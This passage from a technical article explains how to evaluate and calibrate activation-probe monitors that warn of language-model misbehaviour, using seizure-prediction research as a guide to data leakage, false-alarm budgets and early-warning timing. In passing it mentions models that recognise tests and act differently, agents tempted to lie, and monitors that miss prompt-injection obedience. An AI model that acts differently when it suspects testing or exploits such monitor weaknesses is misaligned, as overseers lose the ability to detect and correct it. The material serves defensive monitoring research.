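where z_t is the classifier's score before σ squeezes it, and c lies halfway between the average z on good tokens and the average on bad ones. Suppose these averages are −3 and +1, so that c = −1. A typical bad token then adds 2 to the sum, and a typical good one subtracts 2 until the sum reaches zero. With an alarm threshold of 10, the alarm comes at the fifth bad token. A single good token with a stray z of +5 adds 6, which the next three good tokens remove.

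Itkin tested this rule on invented content, with classifiers that read the text and the model's word probabilities instead of its activations. The thresholds allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 good tokens. Replacing a linear classifier with a nonlinear one cut the average delay after the invented content began from 30.8 to 17.9 tokens, and accumulating scores cut it further to 13.4. The better classifier therefore helped more than accumulation did. The delays cover only the cases that the detectors caught, at most 40% of the total.

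The same paper gives an approximate formula for the cost of waiting:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

where γ is the average number of good tokens between false alarms, and I is the average amount of evidence that each token adds once the signal has appeared. Making false alarms 100 times rarer, from one per 100 tokens to one per 10,000, doubles the delay. The formula assumes independent tokens and is only a rough guide. For Itkin's best detector, it predicted 5.9 tokens, and the measured delay was 11.5.

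The delay of an early warning is the number of tokens between the first sign of trouble in the activations and the alarm. Early signs may be faint, which lengthens the delay. If each token adds 0.05 units of evidence and the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 tokens, the delay is ln(100,000)/0.05, or about 230 tokens. If the signal first appears 200 tokens before the onset, the alarm will come about 30 tokens after the onset.

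## Keeping test data separate from training data

A probe's test results are misleading if the test data resemble the training data more closely than future data will. Researchers call this leakage. For example, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, describe a data-mining contest on breast cancer in which patients' ID numbers helped to predict the disease, possibly because the records came from several institutions. A classifier that relied on those numbers could do well in the contest but fail on new patients.

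### Shuffled windows in seizure research

Seizure researchers usually cut a recording into windows of a few seconds and train a classifier on them. Shuffling the windows and setting aside a fifth is the easiest way to get a test set, but it puts windows from the same minute of the same recording in both sets, and overlapping windows contain some of the same data. *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection* (Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza, 2023) uses four-second windows that start every half-second, so neighbouring windows share 3.5 seconds of data. It avoids the problem by holding out whole stretches of recording for testing.

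If windows are shuffled before being split into training and validation sets, a classifier can score well without learning anything about seizures. *Machine learning seizure prediction* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers placed fake seizures, unrelated to the patient's biology, in real EEG recordings. They labelled the windows in blocks of time and picked the validation windows at random. A neural network still learned to "predict" the fake seizures.

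For example, suppose the patient is asleep from 03:00 to 03:30, when the windows are labelled "pre-seizure", and eating lunch from 12:00 to 12:30, when they are labelled "quiet". If the training set contains most of the windows from both periods, the network can label the rest just by distinguishing sleep from eating.

Collecting pre-seizure and quiet data on different days causes a similar problem. In *Perturbation‐induced responses improved seizure forecasting in epileptic rats*, the brain signals drifted over time, sometimes by more than they differed between pre-seizure and quiet periods. A classifier could therefore score well just because the periods it compared were several weeks apart. The researchers divided each rat's history into four phases and compared periods only within the same phase.

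Even a gap of a few hours between seizures and the quiet data can hide errors. Wu and colleagues took their quiet data from at least five hours after one seizure and three hours before the next. They then ran the classifier on the hours just after a seizure, which were not in its training data. In four of seven patients, it still labelled more than 70% of the windows from the third hour after the seizure as pre-seizure. It had apparently learned to recognise that a seizure was near in time, but not whether it was still to come.

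Researchers can also leak information by choosing settings on the test data. Wu and colleagues picked the frequency band with the best results and set the intervention time and occurrence period "to achieve better predictive performance", apparently using the same seizures that supplied their final figures. They report a sensitivity of about 92%. Costa and colleagues chose the occurrence period and other settings using only their training seizures, and report a sensitivity of 12% to 13% for prediction. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the choice of settings probably explains only part of the gap.

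### How far accuracy falls

Several studies have measured the effect of leakage by splitting the same recordings in two ways. Brookshire and colleagues trained a network to tell 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The network was almost always right when the recordings were cut into two-second windows and shuffled before the split. It did no better than guessing when all the windows from one person had to stay in the same set, so with the shuffled windows it had probably learned to recognise individual people.

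They also trained a network to detect seizures in 14 patients, and its accuracy fell less. Every patient contributed windows both with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient wasn't enough to get the answer right.

In *Calibrating Deep Learning Classifiers for Patient-Independent Electroencephalogram Seizure Forecasting* (2024), Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues tested seizure forecasting on two datasets. Their network had to distinguish the 15 minutes before a seizure from an equal amount of quiet data, so guessing would be right half the time. In *Randomized Data Splitting Leads to Inflated Performance for Seizure Forecasting Algorithms* (2023), Shultz, Meyer and Irazoqui trained a separate network for each patient and compared splitting the data by shuffled windows with splitting it by time, so that the test data came after the training data.

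Researchers who predict seizures from EEG recordings often pool all of a patient's quiet data and divide it evenly, so parts of one quiet stretch can end up in both the training and test sets. *EEG-based Epileptic Prediction via a Two-stage Channel-aware Set Transformer Network* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with splitting the data by seizure, which keeps each quiet stretch together with the seizure that followed it.

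| Study and task | Looser split | Stricter split | Unit kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues, Alzheimer's diagnosis | 99.8% | 53.0% | person |
| Brookshire and colleagues, seizure detection | 79.1% | 65.1% | patient |
| Shafiezadeh and colleagues, forecasting, first dataset | 82.2% | 53.6% | patient |
| Shafiezadeh and colleagues, forecasting, second dataset | 93.8% | 45.7% | patient |
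| Shultz and colleagues, forecasting, simplest network | 90.9% | about 65% | period of time |
| Zheng and colleagues, prediction (sensitivity) | 79.3% | 72.6% | seizure |

The 65% figure is approximate because Shultz and colleagues report a 27% loss without saying whether they mean percentage points. Their other two networks lost 32.5% and 15.9%. Zheng and colleagues' result is the weakest evidence in the table. It covers seven patients and 26 seizures, so the difference amounts to roughly two seizures. False alarms also fell, from 0.11 to 0.08 an hour, and an alarm that goes off slightly less readily could explain both changes.

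Results fell sharply when the data were split by patient, for two reasons. Splitting by patient removes the leak, and it also makes the task harder, because brains differ and a network that has learned one patient's real warning signs may fail on another's. Shafiezadeh and colleagues found evidence for the second reason. When they trained the network further on two seizures from the new patient, its accuracy on that patient's remaining data rose to 69% on the first dataset and 71% on the second.

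The right way to split training and test data for a seizure device depends on how people will use it. A device that has to work for a new patient straight away needs a split by patient. If the device learns from its owner's past seizures, a split by time is more appropriate. Pale and colleagues note that researchers rarely split by time, although a wearable device that learns as it goes can only use past data.

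Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 published EEG studies clearly kept each person's data in a single set. But the other 46 include studies that deliberately trained a separate classifier for each patient. Some of those may have separated the patient's data properly by time, so the share of studies with leakage is probably lower than 46 in 63.

### What training and test data can share

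Data from a language model can leak at several levels, and most of them have a counterpart in seizure research.

| Shared by training and test data | What the probe can exploit | Seizure counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of one response | its topic and wording | windows from one recording |
| Responses to one prompt | how risky the prompt is | seizures of one patient |
| Prompts from one template | the fixed wording | patients with the same hospital routine |
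| Scenarios from one generator | the generator's habits | recordings from one database |
| One model version | features that retraining may change | recordings from one period |

Suppose a response about tax law falls into a loop, and token 600 is in the training set while token 601 is in the test set. The model computes their activations from almost the same text, so the activations are likely to be similar. The probe can label token 601 correctly because of this similarity, even if the probe has learned nothing about loops in general. A developer can prevent this by keeping all tokens from a response in the same set.

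If the model has answered each prompt several times, responses to the same prompt can land in both the training and test sets, even when each response is kept whole. De Negri and colleagues used 3,630 prompts with ten responses each. If a developer randomly assigned each response to the training set with a probability of 80% and to the test set otherwise, the chance of all ten responses to a prompt landing in the training set would be about 11% (0.8¹⁰), and the chance of all ten landing in the test set would be about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). About 3,240 prompts would therefore appear in both sets, and almost certainly none would appear only in the test set.

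The more the prompt determines the outcome, the more this inflates the results. In the resampling experiments by Kortukov and colleagues, between 12% and 77% of prompts gave the same outcome in all ten responses. A probe can memorise the answer for such prompts. With an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any labels for one activation from each of 4,097 prompts. It could score perfectly on new responses to those prompts and do no better than guessing on other prompts.

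De Negri and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole prompts to each set. They also kept two of their seven prompt sources out of training.

Developers often produce many agent tests from one template by changing a few details. One prompt might ask the agent to summarise a missing file called "sales.csv", and another might ask for "budget.xlsx". Splitting the data by prompt can put one of these in the training data and the other in the test data, although they are nearly identical. The developer should keep all versions of a template on the same side of the split, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* does in one of its agent tests.

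If a single language model writes all the scenarios, they may share patterns that don't show up in any template. For example, the model might mention an urgent deadline in most of the scenarios designed to tempt an agent into lying. A probe could then learn to detect deadlines instead of forthcoming lies. Testing it on new scenarios from the same model would not expose the mistake, but testing it on scenarios written by people or by a different model might.

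Retraining a model can shift its activations, so testing a probe on the old version doesn't show whether the probe works on the new one. The developer has to run the new version on the test prompts and record its activations. Its responses also need new labels, because it may behave differently from the old version.

### A refusal benchmark with repeated requests

Published benchmarks can also have test data that appears in the training data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* examined a benchmark for predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, using activations from before the first token of its answer. Of the 969 different requests in the test set, 207 were also in the training set. Some of the repeated requests were also in the data used to set the alarm threshold.

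The paper then gave separate results for the 762 unseen requests, without retraining the probe or moving the threshold.

| Result for the activation probe | All 969 requests | 762 unseen requests |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| Refusals caught at the 5% setting | 72% | 71% |
| Refusals caught at the 10% setting | 78% | 77% |

The overlap made almost no difference here, possibly because refusals depend on general features of a request, so seeing a particular request in training helped little. A probe for fabricated facts might gain much more from repeated prompts, because whether a model knows one person's birth year may reveal little about whether it knows another's. A developer cannot tell in advance how much an overlap matters, but can check simply by comparing the two lists and repeating the calculation without the shared prompts.

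On the unseen requests, a text monitor that combined word statistics with forecasts from a larger language model reached an AUROC of 0.907 without using Llama's activations. At the 5% setting, it caught 62% of refusals, compared with 71% for the activation probe, and raised slightly more false alarms. The activations therefore improved the forecast, but by much less than the probe's AUROC of 0.942 alone might suggest, because the text of the request already predicted many of the refusals.

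### Shortcuts that survive a clean split

Keeping test data separate from training data doesn't help if a misleading clue works equally well in both sets. Response length is the clearest example. De Negri and colleagues found that a rule based on length alone classified looping responses almost perfectly, because every looping response ran to the length limit.

Topic words can inflate a probe's score even when every test prompt is new. Suppose most of the harmful responses are about chemistry and most of the harmless ones are about cooking. A probe that recognises chemistry will score well, but it will also raise false alarms on a student's chemistry homework. A developer can check for this by training a simple classifier on word counts. If the classifier does about as well as the probe, the test provides no evidence that the probe has learned more than the topic. Adding harmless chemistry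 answers to both the training and test data makes the test more informative.

The riskiness of the prompt is harder to rule out as the source of a probe's accuracy, because it does help predict the outcome. Suppose half of the prompts lead to misbehaviour 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that only distinguishes the riskier prompts from the safer ones gives each response one of two scores. If we pick a random bad response and a random good one, the bad one scores higher 81% of the time, and the two tie 18% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe uses no information from the response.

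This probe would still be useful as a risk rating before the model starts writing, but it can't show when the misbehaviour is about to begin. To test whether a probe can do that, the developer should compare its scores for good and bad responses *to the same prompt*. The probe in the example gives both the same score, so its AUROC on this comparison is 0.5. The comparison only works for prompts that produce both outcomes, which is another reason to sample each prompt several times.

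Instructed lies create a different shortcut. Spontaneous deception is hard to collect, so a developer might tell the model to lie and use its answers as the bad examples. The instruction is part of the text the model processes, so every later activation can carry information about it. A probe can then separate these lies from honest answers by detecting the instruction, and it may miss a lie that nobody asked for.

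Deleting the instruction before recording the activations removes this clue, but the model is then reading an answer that it might not have written without the instruction. A better check includes cases that separate the instruction from the lie. In some, the model receives the instruction but answers truthfully. In others, it writes false statements for an honest purpose, such as the wrong options in a quiz. The most convincing test uses lies that the model told without any instruction, even if there are only a few dozen.

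### Lining up cases on a known onset

Researchers often measure how early a signal appears by aligning responses at the onset of the misbehaviour and examining the activations 10, 50 or 100 tokens before it. For agents, they can count steps instead of tokens. The revealing steps that Li, Guo and colleagues marked in their agent runs allow such a comparison.

The lined-up test is a reasonable way to find out whether the activations contain an early signal, but it uses information that a live monitor will not have, namely that the decisive moment is close. Suppose an honest agent takes 20 steps and reports a missing file at step 12. The lined-up test scores only step 11. A live monitor has to score all 20 steps, and it might raise a false alarm at step 3, when the agent reads an unrelated error message. The lined-up test would not count that false alarm. Across 250 such runs, it would score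 only 250 of the 5,000 steps that a live monitor would have to score.

Preprocessing can also leak information about later text into the forecast. For example, a developer might subtract a response's average activation from the activation at each token to remove differences between topics. But that average includes tokens the model has not yet written at the time of the alarm. Using an average from the training data avoids this. When Shafiezadeh and colleagues tested on new patients, they likewise scaled each new patient's signals with averages from the training patients.

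### When the model recognises a test

Language models often recognise tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). When a model suspects it is being tested, its activations may differ from those in ordinary use, even if the text looks similar. A probe trained on bad examples from staged scenarios and good examples from ordinary chats might therefore learn to recognise tests, and miss misbehaviour when the model doesn't suspect one. The developer can make this less likely by taking good and bad examples from the same scenarios.

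An alarm threshold that produces few false alarms in staged scenarios may produce many in real use, or the scores in real use may be so much lower that the monitor never raises an alarm. Running the probe silently on real traffic shows how the scores differ. It gives much less information about how many real cases the monitor would miss, because misbehaviour in ordinary use is rare and most of it is unlabelled.

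### A splitting procedure

A developer can avoid most of these faults by working in a fixed order:

1. **Decide what will be new in use.** This could be new prompts, new kinds of task or a new model version. The test set has to be new in the same way.
2. **Group related data.** Record the prompt, template, source and generator of every response. Put repeated prompts, paraphrases and translations in the same group.
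3. **Assign whole groups to sets.** Do this before cutting responses into tokens. Use one set for training, one for choosing the layer and other settings, one for the alarm threshold and one for the final test. Keep at least one source or generator for the final test only. With data from live use, test on the most recent period.
4. **Fit everything outside the test set.** This includes averages, scaling and smoothing as well as the probe's weights.
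5. **Try the shortcuts.** Measure how well response length, word counts and the prompt alone predict the outcome on the data used for choosing settings. If one of them does nearly as well as the probe, add harder examples before going on.
6. **Freeze the monitor and run the final test once.** *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* recommends recording digital fingerprints of the model, the features and the thresholds beforehand, so that later changes are visible. It also keeps failed runs in the record instead of replacing them.
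7. **Score every response from its first token.** Use only what the monitor would have at that moment, and report the results for the held-out source separately. If the developer changes the probe after seeing these results, the next test needs new prompts.

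## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms, so the operator has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable before setting the threshold. That limit can be defined per token, response, task or hour, and the same monitor can look excellent by one of these measures and unusable by another.

### False alarms per hour and time under warning

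Quiet EEG has no natural units to count. An hour can be split into 720 five-second windows or 60 one-minute windows, and the share of windows with an alarm depends on the window length. Seizure researchers therefore report false alarms per hour of quiet recording.

After an alarm, many devices stay silent for a while, so that the patient doesn't get repeated warnings about the same expected seizure. Batista and colleagues set this waiting period to the intervention time plus the occurrence period. Since the device can't raise a false alarm while it waits, they leave that time out:

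false alarms per hour = F / (D − F × W)

where F is the number of false alarms, D is the hours of quiet recording and W is the length of the waiting period in hours. With 6 false alarms in 24 quiet hours and a 35-minute wait, the rate is 6/(24 − 3.5), or 0.29 an hour. Dividing 6 by 24 would give 0.25.

The correction matters more when alarms are frequent. A device with a two-hour wait that raises a new alarm as soon as each wait ends produces 12 alarms a day. Dividing by 24 hours gives a rate of only 0.5 an hour, even though the patient is under warning all day. With the correction, the rate becomes infinite because no time outside the warnings is left in the denominator.

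Many studies also report the time under warning, which is the share of the recording during which a warning is active. Alotaiby, Alshebeili and colleagues (2017), in *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals*, predicted 89% of seizures with 0.39 false alarms an hour. But each alarm was valid for up to two hours, so false warnings covered 63% of the normal time between seizures. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* sets a target for time under warning. Each warning lasts 90 minutes, overlapping warnings merge into one, and the system adjusts its threshold so that the total roughly meets the target.

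Researchers have called very different false-alarm rates acceptable. Winterhalder and colleagues argue for a limit of 0.15 an hour, or 3.6 a day, because patients monitored in hospital have up to 3.6 seizures a day on average. At this limit, half of the alarms are false even if the device predicts every seizure. But doctors reduce medication during monitoring, and in normal life the same patients have only about three seizures a month, so 97% of the alarms would be false. *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* still uses 0.15 as its critical value.

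*Early Seizure Detection Based on Cardiac Autonomic Regulation Dynamics* (Pavei, Heinzen and colleagues, 2017) reports 0.49 false alarms an hour in patients for a method that reads heart rhythms. That is more than three times the critical value, but Pavei and colleagues still consider early detection with it feasible. For devices that only detect seizures, *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* gives an accepted limit of 0.5 false alarms in 24 hours, about a seventh of the rate Winterhalder and colleagues allow.

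The false-alarm rate also depends on how alarms are counted. *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting* counts several false alarms within the same hour as one, so its rate would be higher under the formula above.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between patients. In *Enhancing seizure prediction using a DC-SA-EBiLSTM framework with self-attention mechanism*, some patients had no false alarms and one had 0.9 an hour. *Short-horizon neonatal seizure prediction using EEG-based deep learning* reports 0.68 false alarms an hour at 80% sensitivity, many of them in babies who had no seizures during the recording. The rate can also vary by time of day. In *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring*, 65 children used a night monitor between 19:00 and 09:00. The last three hours, when children were waking up, made up 21%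 of that period but had 30% of the false alarms. A language-model operator should likewise check the rate separately for code, fiction, medical questions and other common uses.

### Tokens, responses, tasks and hours

The best unit for counting false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software stops and rewrites a response, the operator should count responses with a false alarm. If a person reviews the agent's whole task, a second false alarm in the same task adds little work, so the operator should count tasks with at least one false alarm.

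Suppose a language-model monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate on 1,000-token responses. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes a response every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, so the monitor raises nine false alarms per hour of generation. This is 60 times the limit Winterhalder and colleagues proposed for seizure devices. To meet that limit, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only one response in 1,200. An operator who only rewrites flagged responses may not need to be so strict. But a busy service may write 1,000 responses at once, which would mean 9,000 false alarms every hour.

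Rates per token look much smaller than they are. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

| Alarm unit | False alarms of the same monitor |
|---|---|
| Token | 0.01% of tokens |
| Response of 1,000 tokens | 9.5% of responses |
| Task of 20 such responses | 86% of tasks |
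| Hour of generation | 17 responses with a false alarm |

The same calculation applies to larger units. If each response has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten responses has about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The 40% figure also assumes that false alarms are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that without this assumption, the rate for the task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if false alarms always occur together, for example because the subject of certain tasks sets off the probe in every response, and 50% if no task has more than one false alarm.

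Dependence makes an even larger difference for tokens, because their false alarms tend to come in runs. If each run lasts 20 tokens, a rate of one token in 10,000 means one run per 200,000 tokens. Only about 0.5% of 1,000-token responses would then contain a false alarm, compared with 9.5% if false alarms were independent. The developer therefore can't work out the rate per response from the rate per token alone, and has to count the responses that contain a false alarm.

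Longer responses are also more likely to raise a false alarm. If 5% of 1,000-token responses raise one and the risk is the same throughout the text, about 19% of 4,000-token responses will. A threshold chosen on short responses will therefore exceed its target false-alarm rate on long ones.

### When misbehaviour is rare

Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 80% of bad responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million responses, it flags the following:

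| | Responses | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 80 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms are correct, which is 0.8%. Better sensitivity would barely help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 bad responses, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms from 0.8% to 7%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only one in 12,500 good responses.

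The monitor is still informative, because a flagged response is about 80 times as likely to be bad as an average one. The operator could send the flagged 1% to a slower and more accurate monitor. If that second monitor confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and only 1% of the false ones, 72 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so 42% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the second monitor would have to reach that 1% rate on responses the first one wrongly flagged, which may be harder to classify than ordinary ones.

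The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the operator uses the monitor. On prompts where one response in 100 is bad, 45% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct with its threshold unchanged.

### Fixing the threshold on separate data

The developer sets the threshold on separate good cases, as follows:

1. Freeze the probe, the layer, the smoothing and any rule that requires several flagged tokens.
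2. Collect independent good cases, counted in the alarm unit and similar to those in live use.
3. Run the monitor over each case from its first token and record the highest score.
4. Sort these highest scores and use one of them as the threshold. Raise an alarm only when a score is strictly above it.
5. Measure false alarms and sensitivity on the final test set.

Recording each case's highest score solves the problem of dependence between tokens, because a good case raises a false alarm if and only if that score passes the threshold, no matter how many tokens the case contains or how closely their scores are related.

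Which score to use in step 4 depends on how certain the operator wants to be. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of guarantee. The weaker one keeps the false-alarm rate within budget *on average* over the sets of good cases the developer might have collected. With n good cases and a budget α, at most (n + 1)α − 1 of them may raise an alarm. For 99 cases and a 5% budget, at most four may do so.

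This guarantee needs only 19 cases for a 5% false-alarm limit. The threshold is then the highest score among them, but those 19 may happen to score low, so there is a 38% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate exceeds 5%.

The stronger guarantee keeps the rate within budget with 95% confidence. Consider a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is 5%. Each good case has a 95% chance of staying at or below it, so the chance that all n cases do is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59. With 59 independent good cases, the developer can therefore use their highest score as the threshold and be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. In general,

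n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Good cases needed: on average | Good cases needed: 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and more data usually gives a better monitor. With 59 cases, the false-alarm rate will average only 1.7%, so the monitor is stricter than the operator wanted and misses more misbehaviour. With 372 cases, the developer can use the twelfth-highest score as the threshold and still be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is within the operator's limit.

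The cases also have to be independent. Ten responses to each of six prompts don't count as 60 independent cases, and 59 tokens from one response count as only one. A developer with too few independent cases can't certify any threshold, and so has no alarm yet.

By the same reasoning, seizure studies need more data than researchers have suggested. To verify a limit of one false alarm a day, Winterhalder and colleagues ask for at least 24 hours of quiet recording with no more than one false alarm. If false alarms come at random, a device that averages two a day would pass this test 41% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a device meets the limit, it would have to run for three days without a false alarm.

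Rare misbehaviour requires a large sample. Certifying the limit of one false alarm in 12,500 responses takes about 37,000 good responses, but the developer doesn't have to label them all. If one response in 10,000 is bad, 37,000 responses from ordinary use contain only about four bad ones. Only responses with scores near the top affect the threshold, so a person can read the few dozen with the highest scores and remove any that are bad.

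### An audit of four monitors

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applied the 95% rule to four tasks. The first was to recognise high-stakes requests, which is classifying the input rather than forecasting. The other three were to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey a prompt injection, and whether a web agent would fail its task. The table shows the probes that used activations alone. Its last two columns give the share of bad cases caught, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

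| Task | Good cases for the threshold | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.94 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| Prompt injection, last token | 100 | 0.80 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| Prompt injection, average activation | 100 | 0.92 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| Web-agent failure | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

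The first two probes were useful and stayed within the false-alarm budget. For high-stakes requests, there were only 69 good cases, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them. This probably explains why the actual false-alarm rate was only 1%, and it may have reduced sensitivity. Adding features of the text raised the share caught from 50% to 64%. For refusals, where the training and test sets shared some requests, these features made no difference at the 5% budget.

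The web-agent task had only 23 independent good cases, short of the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget. The audit therefore reports no threshold, although the AUROC was 0.87. An infinitely high threshold would have produced no false alarms, because it would never have raised an alarm.

The prompt-injection test ran an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in applications such as Slack. The probe produced its score just after the agent read the injected instruction and before its next action. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt raised an alarm, and as caught if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

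The probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, yet at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 bad cases. This can happen if, for example, 6% of good attempts score higher than every bad attempt and the other 94% score lower than every bad attempt. The AUROC is then 0.94, but any threshold low enough to catch a bad attempt also flags at least 6% of the good ones, so a monitor with a 5% budget catches nothing. Counting ten attempts per case makes this worse, because one high-scoring safe attempt is enough for a false alarm. With only 38 cases, the probe's true sensitivity could be as high as about 9%, which would still be too low to be useful.

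The probe that read only the last token had the opposite problem, with false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) at a threshold set for a 10% budget. A monitor that combined activations with text and one that used text alone both had a rate of 20%, so the problem wasn't specific to activations. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test used different user tasks, and the threshold apparently didn't carry over to them. A certificate at 95% confidence gives little assurance if live use differs from the data it was based on.

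At the 5% budget, the text monitor's overall false-alarm rate was 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from Slack tasks, where the rate was 14%.

The choice of alarm unit had a large effect. When Gao repeated the analysis with only the first attempt in each case and set new thresholds, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 when all ten attempts counted. The numbers are small and Gao did this analysis after the main test, so the comparison mainly shows that a result for ten attempts can't be applied to a system that makes only one.

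One experiment on refusals supports choosing a probe by its performance at the budget instead of by its AUROC. Gao retrained the probe to concentrate on the good cases with the highest scores. The AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, but at the 10% budget the share of refusals caught rose from 78% to 81%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced the share caught from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results, so the improvement at the 10% budget needs confirmation on new data.

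The audit concludes that none of the four tasks had evidence good enough to justify using the alarms. This conclusion depends partly on a preset requirement to catch at least 80% of bad cases at both budgets, which some operators might not need. The prompt-injection test also had only 38 bad cases, below its planned minimum of 40, and covered one small model and one kind of attack. The test is strong evidence that an alarm can have a high AUROC and still be useless, but weak evidence about how often that happens.

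### Calibrated monitors for text and agents

Two other studies from 2026 set thresholds in a similar way for monitors that don't read activations, and their false-alarm rates came much closer to the budget.

Schirmer and colleagues used other models to score the safety or correctness of each step of a solution to a maths problem, each turn of a conversation or each token of a response. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score drops below a single fixed threshold. On maths problems and two sets of harmful conversations, the false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit. The simple threshold performed about as well overall as a more complex method that accumulates evidence and trains a separate classifier for every step, and it flagged bad outputs earlier. One version of the complex method exceeded the false-alarm limit when it was set at 5% or 10%.

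A calibrated threshold can't make up for a weak signal. On FineHarm, a dataset that labels every harmful word, a scoring model trained for the task caught nearly all harmful responses. On conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, a general safety model caught less than 80%, even when many false alarms were allowed. Schirmer and colleagues also tried the signal that takes the least compute, the probability the writing model gave its least likely token in each step. With a false-alarm rate of about 30% allowed, this signal caught around half of the wrong maths solutions, compared with over 90% for the separate scoring model.

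In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) monitored agents using their actions and tool-call results. After each step, the monitor estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. They set each threshold on successful runs, using the guarantee that holds on average and a false-alarm budget of 10%.

On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the actual false-alarm rate was between 7% and 9%. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, it was between 11% and 13%, and all 18 trained monitors exceeded the budget. All 18 used the same 718 successful runs to set the threshold and another 718 to test it, so one slightly unlucky split could have affected them all, and the failure is not necessarily systematic. With this much data, chance alone typically produces a gap of one or two percentage points.

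These gaps are much smaller than the one in the prompt-injection audit, where the false-alarm rate was almost double the budget. One likely reason is that every task in the PrefixGuard tests also appeared in the training data, whereas the audit used new user tasks. Huang and colleagues note that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. Operators who expect new kinds of tasks should therefore keep some kinds out of the training data and use them to check the threshold as well as to test the probe.

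Correct alarms can come early or late under the same false-alarm budget. On τ²-Bench, the monitor trained to predict failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failed runs, but on average only 17% of the run remained at the first alarm. The monitor trained to predict failure at any later point caught 88%, with an average of 55% of the run remaining, counting missed runs as zero. A simple anomaly detector with the same nominal budget caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but only with 4% to 8% of the run left.

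## Telling an early warning from a late detection and from chance

A monitor can stay within its false-alarm limit and catch nearly every failure, yet raise most of its alarms too late. It can also raise some alarms early by chance. A developer who claims early warning has to rule out both possibilities.

### Why a score for the whole response hides the timing

To calculate an AUROC over whole responses, developers usually give each response its highest token score. Suppose every bad response starts to misbehave at token 400. The probe's score stays at 0.1 until token 450 and then jumps to 0.9, while no good response ever scores above 0.3. The AUROC is a perfect 1, although every alarm comes 50 tokens after the misbehaviour starts.

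De Negri and colleagues showed that an AUROC computed from each response's highest score doesn't measure how early a warning comes. They took the scores of a probe with adapters, trained to warn of repetition loops in Apertus, and either shuffled them within each response or kept only the highest and set the rest to the minimum. Neither change affects a response's highest score, so the AUROC stayed at 0.9991. With the false-alarm rate capped at 1%, the first alarm came before the loop began in 43% of flagged loops with the original scores, 96% with the shuffled scores and 2% with only the highest score kept. Nobody could use the shuffled version live, because it moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response.

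Taking the highest token score also tends to give longer responses higher scores. If every token in a 4,096-token response and a 500-token response gets a random score, the highest score falls in the longer response 4,096/4,596 = 89% of the time. In the loop experiments, where every loop runs to 4,096 tokens, random scores had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90.

### The Epic sepsis model

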